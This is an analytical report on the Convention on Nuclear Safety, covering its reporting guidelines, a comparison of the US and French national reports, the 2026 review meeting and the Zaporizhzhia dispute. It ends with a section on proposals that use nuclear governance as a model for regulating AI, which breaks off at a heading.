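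### General safety duties (Articles 10 to 16)

These articles apply throughout a plant's life. The table summarizes each article's treaty duty and lists some of the more specific items in the guidelines.

| Article | What the state must take appropriate steps to ensure | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| 10, priority to safety | Organisations involved with plants have policies that give safety due priority | Safety culture programmes; independent assessments; how the regulator puts safety first in its own work |
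| 11(1), money | Enough money for safety throughout a plant's life | How operators finance improvements, decommissioning and waste; whether the provisions are adequate |
| 11(2), staff | Enough qualified and trained staff | Quality of simulators; use of contractors; national supply of and demand for nuclear experts |
| 12, human factors | Plants take account of what people can and cannot do reliably | Programmes to prevent and detect errors; operators' assessments of their own management |
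| 13, quality assurance | Programmes that give confidence that work meets requirements | Audits of suppliers; progress with management systems that cover the whole organisation |
| 14(1), safety assessment | Systematic assessments before construction and throughout a plant's life | New evidence about hazards; main results, including results for individual plants |
| 14(2), verification | Checks that a plant still matches its design and the rules | Management of ageing; operators' internal review of safety cases |
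| 15, radiation | Doses as low as reasonably achievable and within national limits | Doses workers received; releases; results of environmental monitoring |
| 16, emergencies | Tested plans on and off site; information for the public and neighbouring states | Chain of command; classification of emergencies; lessons from exercises |

Articles 10, 12 and 13 overlap a good deal. If a technician installs the wrong valve, the cause may be a company that puts production first, a confusing label, or a supplier that nobody audited. The guidelines spread these subjects over three chapters and suggest cross-references to avoid repetition, so a reader may have to piece together the explanation of an incident with several causes.

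The list for staffing has twelve items, as many as the list for the regulator. One covers how faithfully a simulator reproduces the plant, since operators who train on an inaccurate simulator may learn the wrong response. Another covers the national supply of and demand for nuclear experts, which no single operator could report. On this item, ASNR's Summary cites a programme run by the industry's trade association, which estimated that French nuclear employers, mainly suppliers, would need to recruit about 10,000 people a year until 2033. Readers can compare later recruitment with that estimate. They would have learned much less about a possible shortage from a description of training courses.

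The item on suppliers in Article 13 is also useful because a regulator that inspects only power plants can miss defects that began in a factory. France now carries out targeted inspections for counterfeit parts and falsified documents at suppliers, nuclear sites and companies' central departments.

For Article 15, on radiation, the guidelines suggest that states report the "main" results for workers' doses, releases and monitoring. A state can choose which results are the main ones, and it may prefer to give the total dose for all workers. That total could fall while a few maintenance workers receive higher doses than before.

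For Article 16, an honest report of an exercise is much more valuable than an account of the emergency plan. The item on exercises covers evaluations, main results and lessons, but the list does not mention scenarios. Readers also need to know which scenario the organisers chose, as Japan's 2008 exercise shows. It assumed an accident at only one reactor of Fukushima Daiichi.

### From choosing a site to storing the waste (Articles 17 to 19)

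Article 17 requires states to have procedures for evaluating anything about a site that could affect a plant's safety, and for evaluating the plant's likely effect on people and the environment. States must repeat these evaluations as necessary. They must also consult neighbouring parties that a proposed plant is likely to affect.

The guidelines are fairly specific about hazards. They mention fire, explosions, aircraft crashes, floods, severe weather, earthquakes and the chained natural hazards that the parties added after Fukushima. They also suggest that states report the results of recent re-evaluations. By contrast, the entry on consulting neighbours has only two items, international arrangements and bilateral ones. A state could answer both by naming its agreements, without saying whether a neighbour had objected to a particular plant.

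Article 18(1) concerns defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that one failure does not release radioactive material. The main barriers are the fuel itself, the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's coolant, and the containment. The guidelines suggest describing how far every plant applies this concept and which design principles it uses, such as redundancy (for example, having more pumps than the plant needs) and diversity (for example, using different types of pump, so that one design fault cannot disable them all). They also suggest listing the improvements completed since the state's last report, and the main ones since each plant opened.

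Under Article 18(2), plants must use technology proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis. The guidelines give digital control equipment as an example of a new technology that needs such testing. With this equipment, several supposedly independent safety systems may share the same software fault. The NRC reports that in May 2023 it began allowing companies to use risk analysis to justify how much protection they provide against such faults in the most important systems. A foreign regulator reviewing a similar application could learn a good deal from this. Article 18(3) adds that plants must be easy for operators to manage, and the guidelines mention the design of controls and displays.

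Article 19 covers operation in eight parts. Apart from incident reporting under Article 19(6), the main points are as follows.

| Article | What the treaty covers | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| 19(1) | First authorisation to operate, based on safety analysis and a commissioning programme | Checks that the finished plant matches its design |
| 19(2) | Limits and conditions for safe operation | How operators train staff in the limits and revise them |
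| 19(3) | Approved procedures for operation, maintenance, inspection and testing | Whether the staff concerned help to develop them |
| 19(4) | Procedures for abnormal events and accidents | Procedures based on events or symptoms; severe accidents; sites with several reactors |
| 19(5) | Engineering and technical support | Dependence on consultants and contractors |
| 19(7) | Collecting, analysing and acting on operating experience | How lessons lead to changes in equipment and training; use of international databases |
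| 19(8) | Keeping waste to a minimum; treating and storing waste and spent fuel on site | Storage of spent fuel; procedures for releasing material from regulatory control |

The distinction in Article 19(4) between event-based and symptom-based procedures matters in an accident. Operators using an event-based procedure must first identify what has gone wrong, such as a broken pipe. With a symptom-based procedure, they respond to readings such as temperature and pressure, so they can act before they know the cause.

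France's newest power reactor, Flamanville 3, illustrates Article 19(1). EDF applied to commission it in 2015. The regulator authorised commissioning on 7 May 2024 and separately permitted the first chain reaction on 2 September, the day before it took place. The reactor first supplied the grid on 21 December, and EDF then raised its power in stages, with tests at each. According to ASNR's Summary, "various events" occurred during the start-up and the operator took corrective action. The dates show how the regulator kept control of the process, but readers need the account of those events in the Article 19 chapter to judge how well the start-up went.

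### What kind of information each item produces

The items fall into five kinds, and some items combine two or more.

| Kind of item | Examples | What a foreign reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Secondary legislation (7(2)); siting requirements (17(1)) | What the state requires on paper |
| Practice | Maintenance training (11(2)); supplier audits (13) | The state's account of what regulators and operators do |
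| Data | The regulator's staff and money (8(1)); workers' doses (15) | Figures to follow from one report to the next |
| Results | Findings of safety assessments (14(1)); lessons from exercises (16(1)) | Evidence of what worked and what did not |
| Self-judgements | "Statement of adequacy of resources" (8(1)); adequacy of financial provisions (11(1)) | The state's opinion of its own performance |

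The guidelines call for descriptions of rules and practice far more often than any other kind of information. Besides the examples in the table, the items that clearly call for data are those on the list of plants, radioactive releases, environmental monitoring and incident statistics. Even these items do not specify units or a method of calculation.

No item sets a numerical safety threshold. Apart from article numbers, the only number in the lists is a period of three years, which appears four times: for events at plants, the regulator's staff, the regulator's finances, and reported incidents. The lists set no minimum number of inspectors per reactor, no maximum interval between emergency exercises, no acceptable probability of core damage, and no flood height that a plant must withstand. A state that reports a high dose to its workers can still follow the guidelines fully.

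But the items can make it harder to leave something out. Because the guidelines list workers' doses, a reviewer who knows nothing about the country can notice that they are missing by comparing the report with the guidelines. If the guidelines did not mention doses, a report without them would look normal, and another party would need some reason to raise the matter.

The wording of an item also affects how easily a state can hide a problem in a general answer. The item on safety assessments calls for significant results for individual plants, so an average for a whole type of reactor is incomplete. A state that gives only its regulator's current budget has not fully answered an item on developments over three years. Some items explicitly mention awkward cases, such as plants that do not comply with the treaty or an operator's dependence on contractors. Words like "overview" and "arrangements"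 make it easier to hide a problem, because almost any truthful paragraph fits them.

The French and American accounts of their regulators' resources show the use and limits of such items. ASNR reports about 2,100 staff at the start of 2025, including about 300 inspectors, and a budget of €354 million for the year. The NRC reports a budget of $944.1 million for the 2025 financial year. Its section on staff describes planning software, recruitment and training over about three pages but doesn't give a staff total.

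Neither section gives a three-year trend. ASNR had existed only since January 2025, when France merged its safety authority, ASN, with most of IRSN, the institute that provided expert analysis. ASNR could still have given earlier figures for ASN and IRSN.

In both reports, the regulator judges itself favourably. ASNR states that the range of ages and backgrounds among its staff ensures that it has the qualified people it needs. The NRC states that it had sufficient funds as of October 2024, but it makes no equally plain statement about staff. Its report also reproduces its Inspector General's list of the agency's most serious management challenges, which includes recruiting and keeping skilled people. The Inspector General is an internal watchdog with its own budget and staff, so another party could reasonably give this list more weight than the regulator's own assurances.

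### Independence in the American and French reports: Article 8(2)

The guidelines suggest three items on the regulator's status: its place in government, its reporting obligations, and how the state ensures its separation and independence. The table splits the last item in two because the reports treat separation from nuclear promotion and independence in safety decisions differently.

| Item | United States | France |
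|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Answered: an independent agency within the executive branch, with five commissioners | Answered: an independent administrative authority, with five commissioners |
| Reporting obligations | Answered in general terms: the congressional committees that oversee the NRC, but few specific reports | Answered: annual reports to Parliament, one with a deadline of 1 June, and regular hearings |
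| Separation from promotion | Answered: Congress split regulation from promotion in 1974 | Answered: the regulator has been separate from government and promotional bodies since 2006 |
| Independence in safety decisions | Answered for legal protections; in general terms for a 2025 executive order | Answered: which decisions ASNR takes and which the Government takes |

Neither report omits an item altogether. The French report is clearer on reporting obligations. ASNR must send the Government and Parliament a public report each year on its work and resources, and another on the state of nuclear safety. The American chapter names the committees in each house of Congress and describes an office that keeps them informed, but it does not set out what the NRC must report to them and when.

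The two regulators also have different powers, so it is risky to compare them simply as "independent" bodies. The NRC issues its own safety regulations and licenses plants. In France, after receiving ASNR's opinion, the Government issues the general regulations and the decrees that authorise new plants. A minister is responsible for nuclear safety policy.

Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February 2025, affects these American powers. The White House budget office reviews planned regulations, and an agency cannot finalise a "significant regulatory action" until the review is complete. The NRC had long been exempt from this process, but the order revoked the exemption for all independent regulatory agencies. It also directs the heads of these agencies to consult the President's office regularly and coordinate their policies and priorities with it.

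The NRC describes all this accurately in section 8.2 of its report. It adds that the order must be implemented consistently with the law and does not impair an agency's legal powers. It ends the section by saying that it is "currently evaluating" the order. It does not discuss whether a nuclear safety rule would count as significant, or what would happen if the NRC and the White House disagreed about one.

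The NRC completed the manuscript in August 2025, six months after the order, so it may not have settled these questions by then. It published the report in May 2026, after the review meeting had ended, with that sentence unchanged.

A hurried reader could easily miss the passage. To help reviewers, the American report includes a table of changes since the previous report, and the entry for section 8.2 reads "Updated to describe independence of the agency". The section on the NRC's relations with the rest of the executive branch, which the table marks "No changes", describes the budget office's role in the agency's funding but not the office's new role in reviewing regulations.

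Section 8.2 does not mention Executive Order 14300, which also concerns the NRC. A notice on the web page for the NRC's *The United States of America National Report* (2016) describes activities specified in that order as critical work that would continue if government funding lapsed.

The treatment of the February order is still a good example of how an item can draw out information. The treaty requires separation from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and a government could argue that a budget office does neither. The guidelines also cover how the state assures the regulator's independence in making safety decisions. The order plainly belongs under that item, so a report without it would have been incomplete. It is impossible to tell whether the item caused the NRC to include the order, since the order was public and other parties would probably have asked about it anyway.

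The NRC's separation from promotion is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 led the NRC to rewrite its mission statement, which now describes the agency as protecting public health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology. One could read this as a promotional task. The NRC would presumably reply that the statement still mentions safety first and that, as the NRC's Summary says, the Act preserves its role as an independent regulator. Section 8.2 relies on the 1974 split and does not address the new wording.

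France also changed its regulator to suit an expansion of nuclear power. Until the end of 2024, ASN took most regulatory decisions and IRSN provided much of the technical analysis. The two then merged into ASNR, which presents the merger as a major achievement and lists more efficient procedures among its aims, along with independence and transparency. The people who assess a plant now work in the same organisation as those who decide what to do about it. The law requires ASNR to keep the two activities distinct internally, but outsiders will find it harder to see a disagreement within one organisation than between two.

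### Safety assessment in the two reports: Article 14(1)

The treaty requires comprehensive and systematic safety assessments throughout a plant's life. The guidelines suggest that reports describe periodic assessments, with references to appropriate standards, and explain how these take account of new evidence. Neither sets an interval between assessments, which allows two quite different systems.

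French law requires ASNR to state every ten years the conditions under which each reactor may continue to operate. The Summary of its report describes the latest round for 1,300-megawatt reactors, which are approaching or have passed 40 years of operation. EDF had to aim for safety objectives in line with those for the newest generation of reactors. It extended its analysis to severe accidents, including extreme situations beyond those the plants were designed for, and identified many modifications.

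On 1 July 2025, ASNR set requirements for the most significant of these modifications. Its decision concluded the generic stage of the review, which covers all reactors of this type. EDF was due to begin the work at the first reactor of the Paluel plant in early 2026.

This answers the item on periodic assessments directly. It gives results for a reactor type, but the guidelines also call for significant results for individual plants. On hazard assumptions, the Summary says that each review considers international climate projections, such as those for sea level and heatwaves. EDF also re-examines its projections when a weather event exceeds certain criteria. Japan's 2010 report had nothing comparable on tsunamis.

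The public also took part, first through technical discussions in 2022 and 2023, and then through meetings near the plants and an online consultation. Some 250 questions came up in the technical discussions, particularly about the containment and external hazards.

The American system relies mainly on continuous oversight. The NRC inspects plants, tracks performance indicators in areas such as emergency preparedness, and can impose new requirements at any time. In the Article 14 chapter, a section called "The United States and Periodic Safety Reviews" defends this approach as an alternative to periodic safety reviews. One of its six parts is titled "License Renewal Confirms Safety of Plants", and another compares the NRC's process with international safety reviews.

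That argument has some merit. A regulator that finds a serious fault should not wait for the next ten-yearly review, and continuous oversight can spread improvements over time. But licence renewal is not a close substitute for the French review. It focuses on ageing, whereas the French review also compares an old design with the safety objectives for new designs. The owner decides whether to apply for renewal, typically on economic grounds. By August 2025, 97 American reactors, some of them since closed, had received permission to run for up to 60 years, and 13 for up to 80.

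ASNR acknowledges that the French method of deciding every ten years does not give the government enough warning of safety problems that could affect its energy policy. In 2023 the regulator therefore told EDF to identify what might prevent its reactors from operating beyond 60 years.

The American defence of continuous oversight hardly changed between the 2022 and 2025 reports. In the NRC's table of changes, five of the seven entries for that section show no changes, and the other two show only editorial changes or updated references. This is consistent with the guidelines, under which each report should stand alone, but a party unconvinced by the argument in 2022 would find little new in the 2025 version.

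## 2023 to 2026: how states question each other's reports

A Contracting Party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that doubts something in another's National Report can question it in writing before the review meeting, and should get a written answer. The Convention has no closer check on what a state writes. The parties sent each other 5,481 questions before the April 2026 meeting. They had reformed the procedure less than two years earlier, after a difficult period.

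### A lost meeting and a reform

The pandemic had prevented one review meeting, so the eighth and ninth were held jointly in Vienna from 20 to 31 March 2023. According to the entry *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* in the *Yearbook of International Environmental Law*, 81 of the 91 parties attended. The full-scale war in Ukraine had begun a year earlier, and several parties reported extra emergency preparations because of armed conflict.

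It is unclear whether the parties agreed on a Summary Report in 2023. The yearbook mentions a published one, but when the parties looked back in 2026 at the eight common issues from the joint meeting, they cited the President's Report, which does not need consensus. If one party had blocked the Summary Report, the President's Report would have been the obvious place to record those issues.

The pandemic also led to a new task for the president of the review meeting. Under the IAEA's November 2023 review guidelines, the president should propose how to continue the process when the parties cannot meet in person. The parties still have to approve the proposal by consensus.

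A more lasting problem was the growth in membership, from 61 in 2008 to 91 in 2023. Anna Bradford, director of the agency's division for nuclear installation safety, said in the IAEA's anniversary article that this growth caused logistical and resource problems for the review and the secretariat. The parties met in Vienna on 3 and 4 September 2024 to deal with it. According to the IAEA's *Third Extraordinary Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2024), they wanted to maintain the "long-term balance" between the Convention's effectiveness and its efficiency.

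The parties adopted 13 proposals, including a new way of forming Country Groups. They also shortened the sessions and introduced checklists for awarding praise.

The secretariat now sorts the parties into four categories, which the parties approve:

- countries with a large nuclear programme
- countries with a small programme, including those still building their first plant
- countries without reactors that have announced plans for a programme, or that volunteer to report more fully
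- countries without reactors or plans that choose to report only the minimum.

The review guidelines require at least a report on Article 16(3), which covers emergency plans in countries near a foreign plant. The reporting guidelines only encourage such countries to report on Article 16.

The parties then fill the groups by lot, one category at a time. If three of the seven countries with the most reactors land in the same group, the parties repeat the draw. The old method kept the largest nuclear countries apart, but two of them can now be in the same group, where their regulators have to study each other's reports in detail.

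### From the report to the findings

The tenth cycle ran as follows.

1. About 19 months before a review meeting, the parties form the Country Groups and elect officers. They did so on 5 September 2024, the day after the extraordinary meeting, and chose to have seven groups. Each group has a chair, a vice-chair, a coordinator and a rapporteur, all from countries outside the group.
2. States had to submit their National Reports to a secure database by 1 September 2025.
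3. They had until 15 December 2025 to post questions and comments. A party may question any report, but it should study those of its own group most closely.
4. Each coordinator sorts the questions by article, looks for trends and circulates an analysis two months before the meeting. The state concerned sees the analysis first and can clarify points.
5. States had to answer the questions in writing by 16 March 2026.
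6. The rapporteur drafts a Country Review Report on each member of the group, with proposed findings, and posts it two weeks before the meeting.
7. From 13 April 2026 the parties met in Vienna. The seven groups held parallel sessions on five days, discussed their members' reports one by one and agreed on the final Country Review Reports.
8. The rapporteurs present these findings to all the parties, and the countries can respond. On 24 April the parties adopted a public Summary Report by consensus.

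Countries that join late miss part of this process. They can submit a report up to 90 days before the meeting, which in this cycle was about a month after the deadline for written questions. Mongolia submitted its report on time, on 31 December 2025, but Uzbekistan's arrived on 2 March 2026, six weeks before the meeting. Both reports came after the question deadline, so written questions about them counted only if the state concerned and the chair of its group agreed.

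A commissioner of the French regulator, ASNR, chaired one of the groups, which had 14 members according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Ukraine, Canada, Romania, Armenia and Slovenia have operating reactors, and the other nine members, including Poland, Ghana and Iceland, do not. A group with 14 countries to cover in five days can spend only a few hours on each.

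Much of the questioning therefore has to be in writing. ASNR drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries. France received more than 240 questions, and ASNR's departments and the French operators prepared the answers.

A session begins with a short presentation by the state under review. Members of the group can speak throughout. Parties from other groups can take part if they have already sent substantive written questions or comments on that state's report; otherwise they can only listen. ASNR's deputy director general gave France's presentation on 17 April, and an EDF executive added the operator's view. The discussion covered safety improvements to existing reactors, the reform that created ASNR, and skills.

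The group then has to agree on the Country Review Report by consensus. The state under review is a full member of the group, so on a literal reading of the guidelines it can veto a finding about itself. A milder finding is more likely than a veto, because a regulator that rejected well-founded criticism in front of a dozen others would probably lose some respect. The consensus rule is still a weakness, because the procedure has no sanction other than the group's criticism.

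The reform also removed two items from the suggested contents of the Country Review Report. The 2023 guidelines suggested that a group comment on whether the National Report covered the topics in the reporting guidelines, and on how transparent it was. The IAEA's 2025 text includes neither. Reviewers can still comment in a separate template on whether a report has the information they need to understand how the state meets its obligations. But if a state skips half the suggested items, its group no longer has a standard place to record that, which removes some of the pressure to follow the reporting guidelines.

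However, the new list for the Country Review Report includes a factual statement on the Vienna Declaration, which is still not among the suggested items in the reporting guidelines.

### The four kinds of finding

The review guidelines define four kinds of finding.

| Finding | Definition | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A difficult issue for the state, which may be a demanding task beyond its day-to-day work or a weakness it needs to remedy | 164 |
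| Suggestion | An area for improvement, where the state needs to act to carry out its treaty obligations better | 57 |
| Area of Good Performance | A commendable practice, policy or programme that the state has carried out effectively, and that other parties may also have | 207 |
| Good Practice | A new or revised practice, policy or programme that contributes significantly to safety. At least one party has tried and proven it, few others have adopted it, and countries with similar programmes could use it | 22 |

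The 2025 guidelines also define a Major Common Issue as a significant safety issue that many parties share. These issues are not findings about any one country.

A Suggestion is the closest a group comes to telling a state that it is not doing enough under the treaty. The groups recorded almost three times as many Challenges, which are easier for a government to accept. A Challenge can be a shortage of inspectors, but it can also be a heavy workload at a regulator that is performing well. Often the state under review has already identified the Challenge itself.

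For example, ASNR lists two "key issues" from France's review, which were presumably Challenges. Both are difficult, but neither is a failing. One is how to examine several applications for new reactors at the same time, and the other is ASNR's position on running existing reactors for more than 60 years.

### How much effort the parties made

Of the 98 parties, 85 submitted a National Report, 11 of them after the deadline, and 87 attended the meeting. Thirty-three asked no written questions. The parties' lists of countries that missed a step or a deadline overlap a good deal, so only 37 countries appear on any of them. The other 61 reported on time, asked at least one question, answered those they received (some perhaps late), attended the meeting and gave a presentation.

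Most of the 37 have no reactors. All 13 parties that submitted no report also asked no questions. Eight parties sent a delegation but gave no presentation. Bahrain and Uruguay submitted their reports late and then did not attend. Mali and Moldova had also failed to report in 1999.

A few cases are more worrying because they involve countries with nuclear plants. China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes, submitted its report late, so other regulators had less time to study it. Mexico has an operating plant but asked no questions.

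Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not respond to the questions it received. This is probably the most serious failure to respond, because newcomers have the most to gain from the review. The only other parties that did not respond were Lebanon and Tunisia, and neither had submitted a report that other parties could question, so most of the 79 unanswered questions were probably for Bangladesh.

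Otherwise the parties answered almost every question, sending 5,246 answers on time and 156 late. But the number of questions has only kept pace with the number of reports. In 2008, when there were 57 reports, the parties exchanged more than 4,000 questions, or about 70 per report. In 2026 they exchanged about 64 per report.

Countries without nuclear plants can attract many questions too. Lithuania received 53, according to VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Lithuania removed the last spent fuel from the reactor units of its closed Ignalina plant in April 2022, so it reported for the first time as a country without a nuclear installation. Its report concentrated on emergency preparedness, including for an accident at the plant in neighbouring Belarus. Other parties also asked about licensing, ageing and the prospects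 for small reactors.

### What the figures leave out

These figures are good evidence that regulators in most nuclear countries take the review seriously. But they are poor evidence about the safety of the plants, because Japan had also taken part in every review before Fukushima and responded to each of its Challenges.

The number of Challenges is particularly hard to interpret. A country might have five because its regulator is weak, or because it is building several reactors and its regulator is candid about the difficulties. In the second case, a high number would be a reason for some confidence in the regulator.

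The number of Challenges and Suggestions from 2023 that the parties had since resolved would be more useful, but the Summary Report does not give it. Each Country Review Report should cover this for one country, but only the parties can read these reports.

The public therefore learns about individual findings mainly from the countries that received them, and those countries tend to publicise the praise. ONR (2026), the British regulator's account of the meeting, lists five Good Practices and four Areas of Good Performance but no Challenges or Suggestions. VATESI likewise mentions only favourable comments on Lithuania. ASNR was more forthcoming and published its two key issues.

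ONR also announced that the review confirmed the UK had "fulfilled all requirements" of the cycle. According to VATESI, all participants agreed that Lithuania was meeting its obligations properly. Conclusions like these depend on what each state writes and says about itself.

The same limitation applies to the parties' statement that the National Reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles of the Vienna Declaration. A report can show that a government claims to follow these principles, but not that its oldest reactors are as close to them as is reasonably practicable.

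During the meeting, only twelve of the National Reports were on the IAEA's website for outsiders to compare. The secretariat was due to post the rest on 23 July 2026, except where a government objected.

### Uneven grading

The 2024 checklists were meant to help the Country Groups award Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance consistently. In April 2026 the parties acknowledged that the groups had still used different methods and reached different results. The Summary Report gives no examples, but the French and British results show how hard it is to distinguish a Good Practice from an Area of Good Performance.

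| Subject | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Good Practice: the nuclear industry's plan to anticipate its needs for staff and skills | Area of Good Performance: delivery of the national Nuclear Skills Plan |
| Climate change | Area of Good Performance: adaptation to the effects of climate change | Good Practice: efforts by regulators and licence holders to address its impact on plants |
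| Artificial intelligence | Area of Good Performance: its use in reviewing letters that follow inspections | Good Practice: trial of a regulatory sandbox |

Some of these differences may be justified. Other countries may learn more from a regulatory sandbox, where a new technology is tried out under a regulator's supervision, than from a tool for reviewing letters. The French skills plan may also be more original than the British one. The regulators' descriptions are too short to confirm either possibility.

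But the definition of a Good Practice leaves a lot to judgement. A group has to decide whether a measure is proven, whether it is already widespread and whether it contributes significantly to safety. ONR describes its sandbox work as a trial, so another group might have found it promising but not yet proven. The UK received five of the 22 Good Practices, although 79 parties gave presentations.

The parties could have reduced this problem by having each group review one subject, such as staffing plans, across all the National Reports. They considered this, but at their first review meeting they chose to organise the groups by country so that each group could look at a country's safety as a whole. This also let governments send fewer experts, since reviewing by subject would have required a delegate in every group. The choice was reasonable, particularly for small countries, but it means that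 seven groups now have to interpret the same definitions separately.

Inconsistent criticism would matter more than inconsistent praise, because a lenient group lets a state avoid explaining a weakness in its next report. Inconsistent praise does little harm beyond encouraging flattering press releases. The checklists cover only the two kinds of praise, so they do not address inconsistent criticism.

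### Two states reporting on one plant

Russia claimed in its National Report that the Zaporizhzhia plant had come under its jurisdiction. Euratom and every EU country except Hungary condemned the claim in a joint written statement to the meeting at the IAEA. Eleven other countries, including Canada, Japan and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the statement.

These governments argued that Russia was preventing Ukraine from meeting its obligations under ten articles of the Convention. Ukraine's regulator no longer has access to the site, so Ukraine cannot maintain a system of inspection there, ensure that the plant has enough qualified staff, or check that its physical condition still matches its design.

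The governments also opposed any restart of the reactors, because the plant does not have enough cooling water, reliable outside power or regular maintenance. Ukraine's regulator, the only one these governments recognise, has ordered all the reactors to stay in cold shutdown, so a restart would violate its order.

The UK government asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting on Zaporizhzhia. It cited Article 4, which requires each party to implement the treaty through its own national law. It argued that a report by a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant is not credible and could undermine the whole review.

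The parties did not do so in the Summary Report, which Russia could have blocked. They agreed on the sentence about an unnamed party that had lost control of an installation, and added a footnote. According to the footnote, the President's Report contains "disagreeing statements" by some parties about the reporting on the plant. The footnote does not identify who disagreed with whom, which presumably made it acceptable to both sides.

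At the opening session, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, urged delegates to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere and concentrate on technical matters. According to ASNR, the situation in Ukraine still took up a significant share of the discussions on the draft Summary Report. The EU countries welcomed that the final text mentioned the situation at all.

This compromise kept the review going. Russia gave one of the three presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators, and Ukraine submitted 276 questions to other parties, about one in twenty of the total. If the parties had insisted on settling the dispute first, the meeting would probably have ended without a Summary Report.

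The Convention's review cannot give other countries a reliable account of the Zaporizhzhia plant, because it depends on a state that has both the legal authority to regulate a plant and the ability to send inspectors there. Ukraine has the authority but no access. Russia controls the site, but many other parties reject its right to report on it. IAEA experts at the plant are probably a better source of independent information than either country's National Report, but their presence is not part of the review.

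### What the parties left for 2029

The parties will hold their eleventh review meeting from 9 to 20 April 2029. In September 2024 they agreed to set up the working group for the editorial review of the guidelines, but in April 2026 they had still not adopted its terms of reference. They decided to adopt them through a one-month silence procedure, under which a text takes effect unless a party objects in time. An editorial review should correct mistakes and inconsistencies, so a government that wants common safety indicators will probably have to propose them separately.

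The presidency of the 2026 meeting will also survey the parties on how effective the process is, focusing on the recent changes. Like GAO's 2009 survey, this will collect participants' opinions. It could still be useful on practical questions, such as whether the shorter sessions left enough time for discussion.

Which reactors the treaty should cover is a harder question. ASNR reports that France, Japan and Canada proposed in-depth discussions of this question. Governments could disagree, for instance, about whether a small reactor that supplies only heat to a factory is a nuclear power plant. If it is not, the Convention does not require the state to report on it.

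The subject may come up at the next organisational meeting, due around September 2027 on the usual timetable, less than a year before the next National Reports are due. The parties would then discuss how to address it during the cycle, but not necessarily which reactors to include. Changing the definition would require an amendment, though states can already report on other reactors voluntarily.

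The existing definition, in Article 2(i), is not consistent across languages. On 7 April 2026, six days before the review meeting, the parties received a diplomatic note proposing corrections to the French text. One party had submitted a proposal about the discrepancy to the meeting but withdrew it after the note went out.

Poor participation will also be hard to fix by 2029. The timetable for the Country Groups is already congested and is hard to plan when some countries do not report or attend. The presidents of the 2017 and 2023 meetings had raised similar concerns. The parties have asked the secretariat to allow for this problem in the next timetable and to keep training national officials. Training may help a small regulator that has never written a report, but it will probably do less for a government that has no reactors and sees no reason to take part.

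## 2023 to 2026: nuclear safety as a model in proposals for governing AI

In May 2023, two months after the Convention's joint review meeting, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about how to regulate AI. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, recounts that Senator Peter Welch compared AI with nuclear power, arguing that nobody builds a reactor without a licence, so nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent tests. That month OpenAI also called for an international agency like the IAEA to oversee the most powerful systems. According to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*, the agency would focus on existential risks and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

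Leading AI scientists soon signed a letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) attributes the idea of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI to Altman.

These institutions do quite different jobs, so a call for "nuclear-style" governance of AI can mean several things.

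| Nuclear precedent | How it works | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and IAEA inspections | Inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Limits on chips or on training large models, with inspections |
| The IAEA as an agency | It sets standards, promotes peaceful uses and helps states cooperate | An international AI agency |
| A national regulator, such as the NRC | It licenses and inspects plants | Licences for frontier models |
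| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Experts from nuclear companies inspect one another's plants | Peer review between AI companies |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | States report on their own safety arrangements and question each other | States would report on how they oversee AI |

### Inspections and an international agency

The most ambitious proposals borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is meant to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. According to its notes, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has kept down the number of nuclear-armed states, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea, a former signatory, also acquired them. The draft treaty would also restrict countries that do not join, on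 the grounds that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes national regulation under which companies would notify their government before training a frontier model, and might later have to submit risk assessments and accept audits of their data centres. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. A state without a system certified by the agency could not import advanced AI chips.

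This proposal is closer to the Convention than the title suggests, because the agency would examine how each state regulates. But the agency would pass or fail the state and could withhold something valuable, whereas the Convention's parties can only ask questions and record their findings.

Most other proposals concern the models themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Supporters expect to revise the thresholds regularly, one team as often as every couple of months. In 1994 governments kept numbers like these out of the Convention, partly because such numbers go out of date.

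Some authors would begin with a broad treaty and add details in later protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour such a framework convention, with specific obligations and ways of implementing them on issues where states already agree. The best-known example, according to Scholefield and colleagues, is the UN climate convention of the 1990s, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement.

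*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* found that international leaders suggested an AI agency more often than the other three models it compared, but it warned the UN against creating a very broad agency without a specific mandate. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued in 2023 that an agency under the UN could help bring American and European rules closer together.

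Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, looked at the IAEA's two tasks of promoting nuclear technology and controlling it. An AI agency with both tasks would combine, at the international level, functions that the Convention keeps separate within each country. It might still need both to get states to join, since those without frontier AI companies would want some benefit from membership.

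### What researchers have studied

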